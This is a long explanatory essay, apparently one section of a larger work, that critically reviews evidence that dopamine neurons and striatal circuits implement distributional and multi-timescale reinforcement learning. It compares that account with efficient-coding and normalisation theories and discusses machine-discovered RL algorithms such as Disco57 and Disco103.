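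In the last test, the team tried to reconstruct the distribution of rewards from the neurons' responses. If a neuron has an asymmetry of 0.75 and a reversal point of 7.5, the 0.75 expectile of the rewards should be 7.5. Each neuron supplies one such condition, and the team searched for the set of 100 rewards that best satisfied all of them. The result resembled the true distribution, including several of its peaks. The same procedure failed on simulated neurons that followed ordinary TD learning, and it worked much worse on the real neurons when the team distorted their asymmetries.

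### Cues that promise a reward with a certain probability

In the other task, the drop was always 3.75 μl, and three odours signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of receiving it. The 31 dopamine neurons recorded in this task came from a different group of five mice.

The test compares each neuron's response to the 50% odour with its own responses to the 10% and 90% odours. A mouse that dislikes gambles might treat 50% as closer to 10% than to 90%, but on the standard theory that would shift every neuron equally. Instead, 10 of the 31 neurons were significantly optimistic, responding to the 50% odour more as they did to the 90% one, and 9 were significantly pessimistic. Dabney and colleagues put the number expected by chance at about three.

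Neighbouring cells that release GABA, a chemical that inhibits other neurons, showed the same mixture. In the mouse with the most recordings, 12 of 36 such cells were optimistic and 11 were pessimistic. These cells probably supply the prediction that dopamine neurons subtract, because Eshel, Bukwich and colleagues had found that exciting them reduces the dopamine response to water, much as expecting the water does.

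Most of the neurons came from different sessions, and a mouse may expect more on some days than on others, so the differences between neurons could reflect differences between sessions. The team checked whether neurons looked more optimistic in sessions where the mice licked more eagerly after the 50% odour, and found no relationship. Four dopamine neurons recorded in a single session also differed significantly. This is reassuring, but all four came from the probability task. Eshel and colleagues report 11 pairs of identified dopamine neurons recorded together in the drop-size task, which would allow a more direct check of the reversal points.

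Dabney and colleagues also decoded the rewards in this task, and the match was good for all three odours. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because they couldn't measure the asymmetries here and instead estimated each one from the neuron's response to the 50% odour. When a reward comes half the time, a predictor's value is directly proportional to its asymmetry, as in the worked example, so estimating the asymmetries this way comes close to building in the right answer for the 50% odour.

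### The model that fooled the analysis

The supplement to the study uses the drop-size task to examine several ways in which neurons that all share one prediction might produce the same results. It also describes a version of distributional learning in which the asymmetry lies in the synapses that receive dopamine rather than in the firing of the neurons.

| Model | Repeatable differences in reversal point? | Link between asymmetry and reversal point |
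|---|---|---|
| Standard TD plus random noise | No | None |
| Standard TD plus a constant offset for each neuron | No | None |
| The same offset, but firing levels off at a floor and a ceiling | Yes, but false | Negative |
| An offset that appears only at the moment of reward | Yes | None |
| Neurons differ in asymmetry but share one prediction, and firing levels off | Yes, but false | Not positive |
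| Distributional learning, asymmetry in the synapses | Yes | None |
| Distributional learning, asymmetry in the firing | Yes | Positive |
| *Mouse neurons* | Yes | Positive |

A constant offset alone doesn't affect the analysis, because it raises a neuron's baseline and its response to reward equally, and the analysis subtracts the baseline. Dabney and colleagues then passed the error and the offset through an S-shaped curve and added noise afterward. All the simulated neurons still had the same true reversal point, since a zero error leaves firing at its baseline whatever the offset is. Yet the analysis produced different reversal points, which appeared again in the other half of the data. They write that this happened "to our initial surprise".

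Suppose, for example, that a neuron's firing follows the standard logistic curve, which runs from 0 to 1, with an offset of 2. Its baseline is then 0.88. A reward that is worse than predicted by 1 lowers its firing by 0.15, but a reward that is better by 1 raises it by only 0.07. With enough noise, many of those small rises will look like dips. The analysis will then overestimate the neuron's reversal point, the reward size above which its firing rises. Because the offset doesn't change between trials, the same error appears in both halves of the data.

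So the split-half correlation of 0.58 shows that the neurons differ in some stable way, but not that they make different predictions.

The mouse data ruled this model out because asymmetry and reversal point were linked in the opposite direction. In the model, a neuron near its ceiling reacts weakly to good surprises and strongly to bad ones, so its asymmetry is low while its estimated reversal point is high. In the mice, high asymmetry went with high reversal points. The 5 μl drop also easily made more than 5% of the mouse neurons rise above baseline while more than 5% fell below, which no drop size did in the model.

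That last result doesn't rule out the model where neurons differ in asymmetry but share one prediction, because some neurons in that model can also appear to respond positively and others negatively to the same drop. Only the link and the decoding that relies on it count against this model, so the case against it depends on one correlation.

The correlation could be an artefact of how the response curves are fitted. Suppose a neuron's true response curve flattens for large errors, but the analyst fits it with straight lines. If the neuron has a high reversal point, all the rewards above that point lie close to it, where the curve is steepest. The neuron will then seem to have a steep positive slope, and so a high asymmetry, even if its true response is symmetric.

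Dabney and colleagues tested for curvature and found significant evidence of it in only 6 of 79 tests. This check is not very strong, because they had measured the drops in units of the neurons' average response, which automatically straightens the average curve. In a better check, they refitted the neurons with a curve that bends more than the data do, which works against the artefact. The correlation between asymmetry and reversal point was still 0.41, which means asymmetry accounts for about 17% of the variation in reversal points. The link looks real but weak, although noise in both measurements would make even a perfect link look weaker.

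### How risky was the search?

The link is unlikely to be due to chance. The P-value was about 0.00008, which would have passed the usual 5% threshold even after correcting for 600 separate analyses. The calculation treats the neurons as independent, although 16 of the 40 came from one mouse, but the link also held within that mouse.

The predictions were also bold. The laboratory that made the recordings had concluded from them that dopamine neurons are alike, and had specifically tried and rejected separate thresholds. Anyone who trusted that analysis would have expected the neurons to have the same reversal point.

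But a bold prediction tests a theory only if its failure would count against the theory. The link between asymmetry and reversal point is the result that best excludes the rival models, but distributional learning could still have been correct without it, because the asymmetry could lie in the synapses. Dabney and colleagues themselves say that the mathematics fits either arrangement. Identical reversal points would have been much stronger evidence against the theory, at least as an account of these neurons, but several of the other models also produce different reversal points.

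Prior knowledge of the data could also have influenced the analysis. The data already existed, some of the people who knew them best were on the team, and nobody had fixed the time window, the measure of reward size or the shape of the response curve before looking. The team varied all three and got the same pattern, which is about all anyone can do with old data. Resolving the concern requires new data, and later recordings have supplied some. Neuroscience News reports one study in which dopamine neurons mapped possible rewards by both size and timing.

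The effect was also small on any single trial. Letting each neuron have its own asymmetry reduced the error in predicting its firing by only 3.4%. In the team's simulations, a difference of that size corresponded to roughly a 50% difference in how well one can decode the rewards, so it may still matter a lot to a brain area that receives input from many neurons. But the 50% figure depends on how noisy the simulated neurons are, and the simulations assumed that each neuron's noise is independent. Eshel, Tian and colleagues had found that dopamine neurons recorded together share much of their noise.

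### What trained mice can't show

Under the learning rule, unequal step sizes push the predictions apart over many trials. The mice had learned the tasks before the recordings, so nobody observed this happening. The neurons were in the state the rule would produce, but another process might produce it too.

Dabney and colleagues list predictions that would test the learning itself. A neuron's degree of optimism should predict how fast its expectation changes after good and bad surprises. When a reward shrinks, optimistic neurons should be slower to lower their expectations. A neuron that is optimistic in one task should also be optimistic in another, even though its reversal point moves. If an experimenter stimulates only the optimistic neurons, the animal should learn a different distribution and behave accordingly.

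The tasks also left out most of what makes TD learning useful. Each trial had at most one drop of water, so there was no next situation to value when the reward arrived. The error at that moment is a distributional version of the Rescorla–Wagner error, and chains of several steps are harder to handle.

Suppose two rewards come in a row, each 0 or 10 with equal chances, and there is no discounting. A predictor with an asymmetry of 0.75 estimates the second reward at 7.5. If it uses only its own estimates, it will estimate the whole sequence at 7.5 + 7.5 = 15. The correct expectile is 13.3, because two lucky draws are rarer than one. To get this right, a predictor has to use all the predictors' estimates of the next situation.

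Langdon and Daw argue that the different predictions can exist only if each group of dopamine neurons mostly trains its own estimate, since thorough mixing would pull all the estimates back to the average. (Dabney and colleagues found in simulations that a fair amount of mixing does no harm.) Yet at every step of a longer task, the brain would have to combine information from all the groups. It is unclear how the dopamine system could do both, or whether it does. Lowet and colleagues add that the calculation is straightforward for quantiles but currently takes a lot of computation for expectiles, which are what the neurons seemed to encode.

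The study also did not show that mice use this information. They had no choices to make, because they received water whatever they did. In principle, an animal close to starving could rely on its optimistic predictors and gamble on a large meal. Langdon and Daw say the next test of the algorithm is whether animals use this information in risky decisions.

In AI, distributional learning has helped mostly by training networks to distinguish more of what they see. The game-playing programs still choose their actions by the average predicted reward. Dabney and colleagues demonstrated the benefit with a network that saw photographs of dogs and birds and had to predict a reward. Dogs brought −1 or +3 with equal chances, and birds always brought +1. Both averages are 1, so a network trained only on averages didn't learn to tell dogs from birds, but a distributional network did. When dogs began to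 bring +3 every time, the distributional network learned the new values much faster. Most of this advantage disappeared when the team replaced the animals with aeroplanes and ships at the moment of the change, as expected if the advantage came from having learned to recognize dogs and birds. It isn't known whether a mouse's brain benefits in this way.

The largest gap is the choice of rival models. The alternatives in the supplement are all versions of TD learning with added noise, offsets or limits on firing. None starts from a different idea of why dopamine neurons should differ, such as efficient coding, the principle that neurons are tuned to carry as much information as possible. *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* points out that the 2020 findings don't explain where the asymmetry comes from, and proposes that it arises from the way neurons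 rescale rewards. If a rule for representing rewards efficiently also gives neurons with high reversal points a high asymmetry, the one correlation that excluded the other models will not exclude that rule.

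## Do other theories explain the same neurons?

Two other theories also predict the most telling result of the 2020 study by Dabney and colleagues, the link between a dopamine neuron's asymmetry and its reversal point. The first comes from research on the senses and describes how neurons can encode rewards accurately with few spikes. The second starts from the assumption that a neuron's response levels off as rewards get larger.

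### A code that saves spikes

Fred Attneave and Horace Barlow proposed efficient coding for the senses in the 1950s and early 1960s. In *Reward prediction error neurons implement an efficient code for reward* (2024), Schütt, Kim and Ma applied it to dopamine neurons. They assumed that a neuron's firing rate rises along an S-shaped curve as rewards get larger. Each curve has a gain (the highest firing rate it reaches), a midpoint (the reward that produces half that rate) and a slope. They then worked out which set of curves carries the most information about the reward just received, for a fixed number of neurons and a fixed average firing rate.

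In the best code, the curves are steepest where rewards are common, and the midpoints spread out over the distribution of rewards. The gain is higher for neurons with higher midpoints. It is proportional to

1 / (1 − P)^c

where P is the share of rewards that fall below the neuron's midpoint and c is a number between 0 and 1. A neuron with its midpoint at the median responds strongly to half of all rewards, while one with its midpoint at the 90th percentile responds strongly to only one in ten. If c is 1, the second neuron can fire five times as hard as the first for the same average cost. With a lower c, the code puts extra neurons at the high end instead. The value that best fits the mice, 0.67, gives a ratio of about three.

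The asymmetry follows from the gain. Suppose two neurons both fire 5 spikes per second at rest, but one can reach only 6 and the other can reach 20. The first neuron's resting rate is near the top of its curve, where the curve flattens. On a standard logistic curve, one step up from there adds 0.6 spikes per second and one step down removes 1.1, for an asymmetry of 0.35. The second neuron's resting rate is near the bottom of its curve, so one step up adds 4.5 and one step down removes 2.8, for an asymmetry of 0.62. In the efficient code, high-gain neurons also have high reversal points, so asymmetry rises with reversal point. The derivation does not involve unequal learning from good and bad surprises.

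Schütt and colleagues compared this code with 39 of the 40 mouse neurons from the drop-size task, leaving out one that never fired above its baseline. They set four parameters to match the neurons' midpoints, reversal points and average gain, and then checked three trends. Asymmetry rose with reversal point (correlation 0.83), as did gain (0.64), while slope fell (−0.55). Nobody had reported the gain and slope trends. The basic distributional rule explains only the asymmetry trend.

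The correlations may be somewhat too high. Schütt and colleagues estimated each neuron's reversal point and asymmetry from the same trials, so the same noise could affect both. The gain is also hard to measure in a neuron whose firing is still rising at the largest drop, because the data don't show where its curve would level off. A curve with a higher ceiling, a higher midpoint and a gentler slope can then fit almost as well, and such errors would exaggerate both new trends. They should affect the midpoint more than the reversal point, so they probably aren't the whole explanation.

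A second test used 40 dopamine neurons from two monkeys. One cue meant that 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 ml of juice were equally likely. With the other cue, the middle amount came 11 times in 15. The average was the same, but 31 of the 40 neurons had steeper response curves after the second cue. The efficient code predicts this, because it makes curves steep where rewards are common. In the basic distributional rule, a neuron's slopes don't depend on the distribution. But the efficient-code model's average change in slope was over two and a half times the real one, even though Schütt and colleagues had fitted the model to these slopes.

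They build on distributional learning and don't present their theory as a refutation of it. To explain how neurons could learn the efficient code, they start with the quantile rule from AI, which moves each neuron's midpoint up and down by unequal steps. They then add a rule that steepens a neuron's curve whenever a reward falls on its steep part, and another that adjusts its gain. After 20,000 simulated rewards, 20 neurons following these rules carried nearly as much information as the mathematically best population.

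In the AI algorithm, the diversity lets the predictors jointly learn the spread of future rewards, whereas in the efficient code, neurons differ so that together they can encode the current reward precisely. The neurons' midpoints still follow the distribution of rewards, so an experimenter could recover that distribution from them even if the animal never does.

### A response that levels off

Louie (2022), in *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning*, starts with divisive normalisation. This is a common operation in the brain, first used to explain responses in the visual cortex, in which a neuron's response to an input is divided by a quantity that grows with that input. In most of Louie's simulations, a reward R produces the response

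U(R) = R² / (σ² + R²)

Here σ (sigma) is the reward that produces half the maximum response. The neuron learns to predict U(R) rather than R. It moves its prediction V by the same fraction of the error after good and bad surprises. Neurons differ only in σ, perhaps because some receive stronger input about reward than others.

Suppose the reward is 0 or 10 with equal chances, as in the earlier example of distributional learning.

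| σ | Learned prediction of U | Reversal point | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.48 | 1.9 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 6.7 | 0.67 |

Under the distributional rule, a predictor with an asymmetry of 0.19 settles at 1.9, and one with an asymmetry of 0.67 settles at 6.7. Louie's neurons settle at the same values without unequal step sizes.

A learner that always adjusts its prediction by the same fraction of its error stops drifting when its errors average zero. If two straight lines, one on each side of the reversal point, describe its response well, this happens when the slope above that point times the average amount by which rewards exceed it equals the slope below times the average shortfall. The same equation defines an expectile, so any neuron that learns its own prediction this way will appear to sit at the expectile that matches its asymmetry, whatever caused the asymmetry.

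That also explains why decoding works. Louie simulated 40 such neurons with the seven drop sizes from the mouse experiment. The neurons' reversal points differed and rose with asymmetry, and the decoding method from the 2020 study recovered the reward distribution about as well as it had from the mouse data.

Louie offers normalisation as the source of the asymmetry in distributional learning, not as a replacement for the theory. But the two accounts make different predictions when rewards change in size. If rewards become 0 or 100, a distributional predictor with a fixed asymmetry of 0.67 moves to 67. Louie's neuron with σ = 20 now receives rewards far up its curve, so its asymmetry drops to 0.19 and its reversal point moves only to 19, which changes it from optimistic to pessimistic. Neurons should still keep their ranking from most to least optimistic.

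| | Basic distributional rule | Normalisation | Efficient code | Mouse dopamine neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal points differ when rewards vary | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Asymmetry rises with reversal point | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Slope falls as reversal point rises | Not predicted | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gain rises with reversal point | Not predicted | No | Yes | Yes, though some ceilings are uncertain |
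| Asymmetry changes when all rewards grow tenfold | No | Yes, unless σ adapts | No | Unknown |

The third row follows from Louie's formula, since the curve's steepness at its midpoint is 1/(2σ). The fourth is the best evidence so far for the efficient code over normalisation, because all of Louie's curves have the same ceiling. The last would be a good experiment, but Louie also allows σ to change with recent rewards, as it seems to in other parts of the brain. If σ rose tenfold along with the rewards, the asymmetry would not change, and the experiment could not distinguish the theories.

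### Does the brain still use the AI algorithm?

All three theories hold that dopamine neurons differ in an orderly way and that the differences reflect the spread of rewards. If "the brain uses distributional reinforcement learning" means only that, the alternatives support it. But the AI algorithm also uses separate predictors, each with fixed and unequal step sizes, to learn the distribution of future rewards. The link between asymmetry and reversal point can't show that the brain has these features, because models without them produce the same link.

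The efficient-coding account also weakens the case for convergence. Engineers kept distributional methods because the methods raised scores, and a computer program doesn't save energy by firing fewer spikes. If dopamine neurons differ from each other to save spikes, then the brain and the program have similar arrangements that solve different problems. Their resemblance would be weak evidence that learning from reward has few good solutions.

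A search guided by a theory can also miss trends that the theory doesn't predict. Three papers had analysed these mouse neurons before Schütt and colleagues found the trends in gain and slope, which no earlier theory had predicted.

To choose between the theories, researchers need to observe neurons during learning or find out whether the brain areas that receive dopamine store the spread of rewards. Researchers have tried both in later studies.

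### Monkeys that had to keep learning

*Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* (Muller, Butler and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed two sets of recordings from monkeys. Zeb Kurth-Nelson, one of its authors, had helped lead the 2020 study, so this was not an outside replication.

In the first experiment, two monkeys chose between pictures that signalled different chances of a reward. The team looked for neurons that carried prediction errors and found 41 among 213 in the anterior cingulate cortex, a frontal region involved in learning and decisions. These neurons had different reversal points, and estimates of those points from two halves of the trials had a correlation of 0.44. Two different pictures signalled each chance of reward, and estimates from one set of pictures also correlated with those from the other (0.41), so the neurons weren't simply responding to how a picture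 looked.

The team then measured asymmetry when the monkeys learned whether they had won. It correlated at 0.41 with the reversal point, which was measured earlier in the trial. This improves on the mouse study, where both numbers came from the same response curve, whose shape could have linked them artificially.

Two neighbouring regions, the orbitofrontal cortex and the lateral prefrontal cortex, showed no consistent diversity, but they had only 7 and 26 suitable neurons, too few to be evidence for or against the theory.

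None of this distinguishes distributional learning from normalisation. Cortical neurons often fire more for every cue, even a bad one, so Muller and colleagues had to define the reversal point relative to each neuron's own average response. The reversal point therefore largely measures how the response curve bends, and it correlated at 0.87 with a direct measure of the bend. Muller and colleagues themselves suggest that normalisation may be the deeper explanation.

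The second experiment is more informative. Two other monkeys saw four cues whose values changed every five to nine trials, so they had to keep learning. In Louie's model, a neuron's error shrinks by the same fraction after good and bad surprises. With a learning rate of 0.3, errors of +1 and −1 shrink to +0.7 and −0.7 the next time. In distributional learning, an optimistic neuron should adjust faster after a good surprise, and a pessimistic one faster after a bad surprise.

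Muller and colleagues fitted four models to 94 neurons from the anterior cingulate cortex. The models differed in whether they allowed unequal responses to good and bad surprises, and in whether they allowed unequal learning rates. The model that allowed both predicted held-out trials best. In 33 neurons whose activity met a stricter definition of a prediction error, the imbalance in learning rates was stable across halves of the data (correlation 0.62). Neurons that responded more to good surprises also tended to have higher learning rates for them (correlation 0.37).

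This is the best evidence so far for the part of the algorithm that normalisation leaves out. But none of the four models had a response that levels off, so the team didn't test normalisation directly. That matters because Louie had already shown that a curved response can look like two learning rates. He simulated 50 learners, each with a curved response and a single learning rate, and a standard model with two learning rates fitted their choices well but gave the two rates different values. Those fits were to choices rather than firing, though, and the monkey analysis at least separated response size from learning speed. Adding a fifth model with a curved response and one learning rate would give a clearer test.

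### The same average with a different spread

The 2020 study recorded the neurons that release dopamine, but not the striatal neurons thought to learn from it. Uchida's team wrote in a summary for Harvard's Department of Molecular and Cellular Biology that there had been "scant evidence" that the striatum learns whole distributions. Lowet, Zheng and colleagues looked for that evidence in *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning* (2025).

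Mice learned to associate six odours with different amounts of water. Two odours were followed by no water, two by 4 μl, and two by either 2 or 6 μl with equal probability. The fixed and variable rewards had the same average, so a learner that stores only averages should treat their odours alike. The mice licked equally for both, and their faces, pupils and running didn't reliably differ either.

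The striatum distinguished between reward distributions with the same average but different spreads. Lowet and colleagues (2024 preprint) recorded 13,997 striatal neurons in 12 mice. Two odours that predicted the same distribution produced more similar activity than two that predicted the same average with different spreads. A decoder trained to tell an odour that predicted a fixed reward from one that predicted a variable reward also did better than chance on a second pair, which was not in its training data.

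Contrary to the other results, the team found fewer individual neurons that followed the spread of rewards than odour responses alone should have produced. They then switched to measures of the whole population of neurons. Switching measures gives researchers more chances to find an effect, although several of the new measures agreed and later experiments supported them.

These results are hard to explain if the brain learns only the average. They also show that information about the spread is present before the reward arrives, which the efficient code for reward responses doesn't address. But normalisation would produce the same distinction. A neuron with σ = 2 would learn a higher value for the fixed odour (0.80) than for the variable one (0.70), while a neuron with σ = 20 would learn a lower value for the fixed odour (0.038) than for the variable one (0.046). The two neurons' responses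 together would therefore distinguish the odours.

The team next destroyed many of the dopamine fibres on one side of the brain in five mice before training them. The striatum on that side distinguished fixed from variable odours less well than the healthy side did, but it separated rewarded from unrewarded odours equally well. This supports the idea that the striatum learns the spread of rewards from dopamine. But it is also supposed to learn average reward from dopamine, and that signal survived. Lowet and colleagues suggest that some dopamine neurons survived, or that the other hemisphere supplied the information. They also mention a more radical possibility, that the brain doesn't need dopamine to learn average value, which would undermine the standard theory on which distributional learning builds.

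The damage also made odours harder to identify from striatal activity, which could account for some of the lost information about spread. But most of the extra confusion was between fixed and variable odours, as expected if dopamine normally helps the brain tell them apart.

Finally, the team proposed that D1 neurons make optimistic predictions and D2 neurons, the other main type in the striatum, make pessimistic ones, with D2 activity falling as predicted value rises. If so, the variable odour should look further from "no water" than the fixed odour does in D1 activity, and closer in D2 activity. Imaging of 945 D1 and 1,106 D2 neurons confirmed both of the team's predictions.

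Switching either type on or off with light also changed how much the mice licked, in patterns that this model predicted better than most other distributional codes. A version using quantiles instead of expectiles predicted them about as well. The experiments therefore favour a distributional code in the striatum, but they don't show which statistics it uses or whether unequal step sizes create it.

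### When the reward will come

The value in a TD learner combines the size of a reward with its delay. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5 per second, one drop of water after one second and two drops after two seconds are both worth 0.5. A second learner with γ = 0.8 values them at 0.8 and 1.28, so comparing the two learners' values shows which reward is coming. Engineers have found that using several discount factors can improve AI systems, as learning distributions does.

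Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, estimated how steeply individual dopamine neurons discount delayed rewards. Eight mice smelled four odours, each followed by water after a different delay, between 0.6 and 9.4 seconds. Across 50 neurons, the estimated discount factor averaged 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. Some neurons responded strongly only to the odour with the shortest delay, while others responded to all four.

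The team could decode the delay from the neurons' responses to the odour. Decoding failed when they shuffled which neuron had which discount factor, so the decoder wasn't producing the answer by itself. For three of the four delays, though not the shortest, the decoder also did better than a version that gave every neuron the same discount factor. The 50 neurons were selected from 78 partly because the discounting model fitted them, so it may fit the full population less well.

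The most convincing check used a different task. As mice moved along a virtual track toward water, activity ramped up in 53 of 90 neurons and down in 32. Different discount factors can explain both patterns. If value rises by 20% each second, a neuron that discounts little (γ = 0.9) signals a gain (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08), while one that discounts more (γ = 0.7) signals a loss (0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84). For 43 neurons recorded in both tasks on the same day, the discount factors estimated from each task had a correlation of 0.45, which noise or a quirk of one analysis would be unlikely to produce.

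A neuron's discount factor therefore seems fairly stable, but it is less clear how the brain uses it. The neurons' discount factors were unrelated to how the mice timed their licking. The recordings also don't show that each neuron helps train its own prediction, as its counterpart does in the AI version. A model in which all the neurons shared a single value function explained the ramps about as well as one with separate values. The same uncertainty affects the evidence on reward size, where the algorithm is distributional because it makes separate predictions.

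Margarida Sousa, Joe Paton and colleagues studied the size and timing of rewards together in *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* (2025). They recorded 43 dopamine neurons from six mice, 29 of them from just two animals. Some odours signalled a fixed amount of water after different delays, and another signalled a variable amount after three seconds.

In *Signatures and Consequences of Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, the thesis behind the paper, Sousa (2024) describes how the team decoded a map of likely reward sizes and times from 450 milliseconds of firing after the odour. The decoded reward time was earlier on trials when the mice started licking earlier. This correlation fits the idea that the mice use the information, but it can't show that they do.

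The neurons' discount factors were stable when the team estimated them from separate halves of the trials. The thesis also reports an extremely small P-value for the differences between neurons, but it deserves little weight because the size of the test shows that the team counted 1,000 overlapping resamples of each neuron's trials as separate measurements. Five neurons seemed to value later rewards more than earlier ones. Three of them had never been tested with an immediate reward, and the anomaly disappeared when the team filled in an estimate of the missing response.

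Sousa's theory combines distributional learning with efficient coding, so the study doesn't test one against the other. It does test whether discount factors adapt to the delays that mice encounter, as efficient coding predicts, but the support for adaptation is fairly weak. When the longest delay was removed, the neurons should have discounted future rewards more steeply, and they did (P = 0.04 on a one-sided test). When the shortest delay was removed, they should have discounted less steeply, but the change was not significant (P = 0.3).

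Both studies began with an algorithm. Sousa told the Champalimaud Foundation that the project grew out of a talk by a DeepMind researcher on distributional learning. According to AlphaGalileo's *An algorithm reveals how our brain is motivated*, Alexandre Pouget in Geneva developed the mathematics for the other study, and the Harvard group then applied it to their recordings. Uchida's laboratory also took part in the 2020 study and the striatal work, which means that much of this evidence comes from a few connected teams.

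Mohebi, Wei and colleagues in San Francisco also found some support for several timescales. Their paper, *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* (2024), reports that the time horizon of dopamine signals changes gradually across the striatum. A gradient between regions doesn't show that neighbouring neurons differ, but it makes a single discount factor for the whole brain seem less likely.

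## What is found when the algorithm is not fixed in advance?

Most of the searches described so far started from an algorithm chosen in advance. Such searches should often succeed whether brains and AI systems converge on the same algorithms or researchers find what they look for, so their success doesn't favor either explanation. The two explanations make different predictions about open searches, where no algorithm is specified in advance. An open search should still find values and TD errors if learning from reward has few good solutions, but it should find something else, or something messier, if the matches exist mostly because people looked for them.

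No search is completely open, though, because researchers still have to choose the inputs, the tasks and the form an answer can take. Each choice can build in part of the algorithm they were trying not to assume. A search that can only return versions of TD learning will return one even if the problem has other good solutions. So a result is evidence of convergence only to the extent that the search could have found something else.

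### Learning rules discovered by machines

*Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues, 2021) describes an automated search that rediscovered TD learning from scratch on simple control tasks and grid worlds. The search covered formulas for an agent's loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. But the agents were value-based, meaning that they already used values to choose actions, so the search only had to find a way to train those values. The result is evidence that TD learning is a good way to train values, but not that a good learner needs values at all.

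*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) describes agents with no built-in value estimates. For each situation, an agent produced a set of action probabilities and a list of 30 numbers with no assigned meaning. A separate network acted as the learning rule, taking a stretch of the agent's experience as input and setting targets for both outputs. The rule started out random. The team let many agents learn with it in toy worlds and kept adjusting it so that the agents would collect more reward. The 30 numbers had no direct effect on what an agent did, so they could help only if the rule came to use them.

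The 30 numbers turned into something like values. The team fixed an agent's behaviour in a new grid world and let the rule update only these numbers. Some became large near rewards, and the large numbers spread to neighbouring squares, much as true values do. Two sets that started from different random numbers ended up almost the same, although the method didn't guarantee this. A small network could also predict the true values from the 30 numbers almost as accurately as from the output of ordinary TD learning.

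The agents learned with a discount factor of 0.995, but the small network could also recover the values for discount factors down to 0.9 from the 30 numbers. It couldn't recover them well from a single TD value, though 30 numbers can hold more information than one. Still, the result resembles what Masset and colleagues reported in mice, whose dopamine neurons discount the future at different rates.

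The set-up gave the rule a considerable head start by supplying every term in δ = r + γV(next) − V(current) at each step: the reward, the discount factor, and the agent's predictions for the current and next situations. The rule also received the probability of the chosen action and a signal for the end of an episode. According to Oh and his team, distributional reinforcement learning partly inspired the form of the predictions. *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (2023) describes the arrangement as a generalized actor-critic, a design in which one part chooses actions and another predicts value. That design goes back to the 1983 work by Barto, Sutton and Anderson, which grew out of research on animal conditioning, so this search also relies partly on ideas borrowed from that research.

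The length of the updates also mattered, because the rule updated each agent after every 20 steps, while most episodes lasted between 20 and 2,000. If a choice pays off 100 steps later, no single update covers both the choice and the reward. But the reward can raise the prediction for the situation 20 steps before it, which can then raise the prediction for 20 steps before that, and after five such rounds the effect reaches the choice. Correcting one prediction with another in this way is called bootstrapping, and it is hard to see how else the rule could have taught agents about distant rewards.

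I would not call that a flaw.

Animals presumably also have to learn from short stretches of experience, and if the same limit leads a machine to the same method, the two have converged. But this convergence depends on the limit, because a learner that could store whole episodes and wait for them to end would have much less need to bootstrap.

The textbook version of value was not the best solution even here. The team trained a second rule that received ordinary values from a standard TD method and had to discover only how to adjust the actions. Its training was more stable, but the resulting rule was worse than the first, which chose its own predictions. The first rule had never encountered Atari games in training, yet it produced agents that beat human scores in 14 of them. Overall, it still performed worse than A2C, a standard human-designed algorithm.

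Five years later, a larger project produced rules that matched or beat leading human-designed algorithms on several benchmarks, including some with games the rules had not been trained on. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), a summary of the team's *Nature* paper, describes Disco57, discovered on 57 Atari games, and its successor, Disco103, discovered on a wider set of environments. The free predictions took on meanings that the team calls novel, such as signalling upcoming large rewards and how random the agent's choices would soon be.

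The agents in this large, open search already had values. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, examined Disco103 and describes a separate value output trained on a TD quantity. The free predictions did not have to duplicate that output, so their novelty is little evidence of whether value would have emerged without it.

Luo also found a component that plain TD learning lacks, a memory that the rule carries from one update to the next. In a simple game of catching a falling object, agents using Disco103 learned well when Luo multiplied the rewards by anything from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo kept resetting the memory to zero, they learned well only with multipliers from 1 to 1,000.

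| Search | What people built in | What they left open | What emerged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss formulas (2021) | Agents that choose by value | How to train the values | TD learning |
| Thirty free predictions (2020) | The terms of the TD formula, a separate output for predictions, short updates | What to predict and how to use it | Value-like predictions over several horizons, with bootstrapping |
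| Disco57 and Disco103 (2025) | In Disco103 at least, a value output trained on a TD quantity | What else to predict | Signals of large rewards and of the agent's future randomness |

A small rerun suggests that it is hard to match TD methods from a random start. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, repeated the discovery procedure on 16 artificial games whose rules came from random neural networks. The resulting learning rule beat its untrained version on all 26 test games, but DQN, which trains its values toward a TD target, scored higher on most of them, including all six designed by people. The comparison may have favoured DQN, because Gaspard kept only artificial games that a variant of DQN could learn. The result is also weak evidence about what a longer search would find, because it comes from a single run with under 1% of the experience used for Disco57.

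### Models of animal choice

Researchers have to infer an animal's algorithm from its behaviour, usually by fitting a model such as Q-learning. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) instead fitted networks of one to four units, which don't have to represent values. Each network receives the animal's last action, the situation it led to and the reward, updates its units, and outputs the probability of each next choice.

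The team compared these networks with more than 30 standard models. Some were versions of Q-learning, while others planned ahead using a model of which actions lead where, or used Bayesian inference to infer which option was currently better. In every dataset, the networks predicted the choices of monkeys, rats and mice better than any standard model. Two units were enough in most tasks and four in the hardest one, so the animals seem to track very few quantities.

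The improvement was reliable but in some cases small. A network with one or two units has 40 to 80 adjustable parameters, while the standard models have 2 to 10. To keep the comparison fair, the team tested every model on trials that had not been used to fit it. The networks needed 500 to 3,000 trials from an animal to predict better than the simpler models, which did better with less data. Researchers running short experiments could therefore have preferred textbook models for years even if the animals did not follow them.

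To check whether the networks could capture a textbook learning algorithm, the team simulated Q-learners and Bayesian learners and fitted networks to their choices. The networks predicted those choices as well as the models that had generated them. So if the animals had been simple Q-learners, the networks fitted to their choices should have looked like Q-learning.

One monkey's network looked somewhat like a prediction-error learner. The monkey chose between two options, and the better one switched without warning. An unexpected reward changed its preference a lot, as a prediction-error rule requires, whereas a Bayesian learner that is confident in one option barely reacts to a single surprising reward from the other. Unlike the Bayesian model, the monkey also didn't treat a failure of one option as a success for the other.

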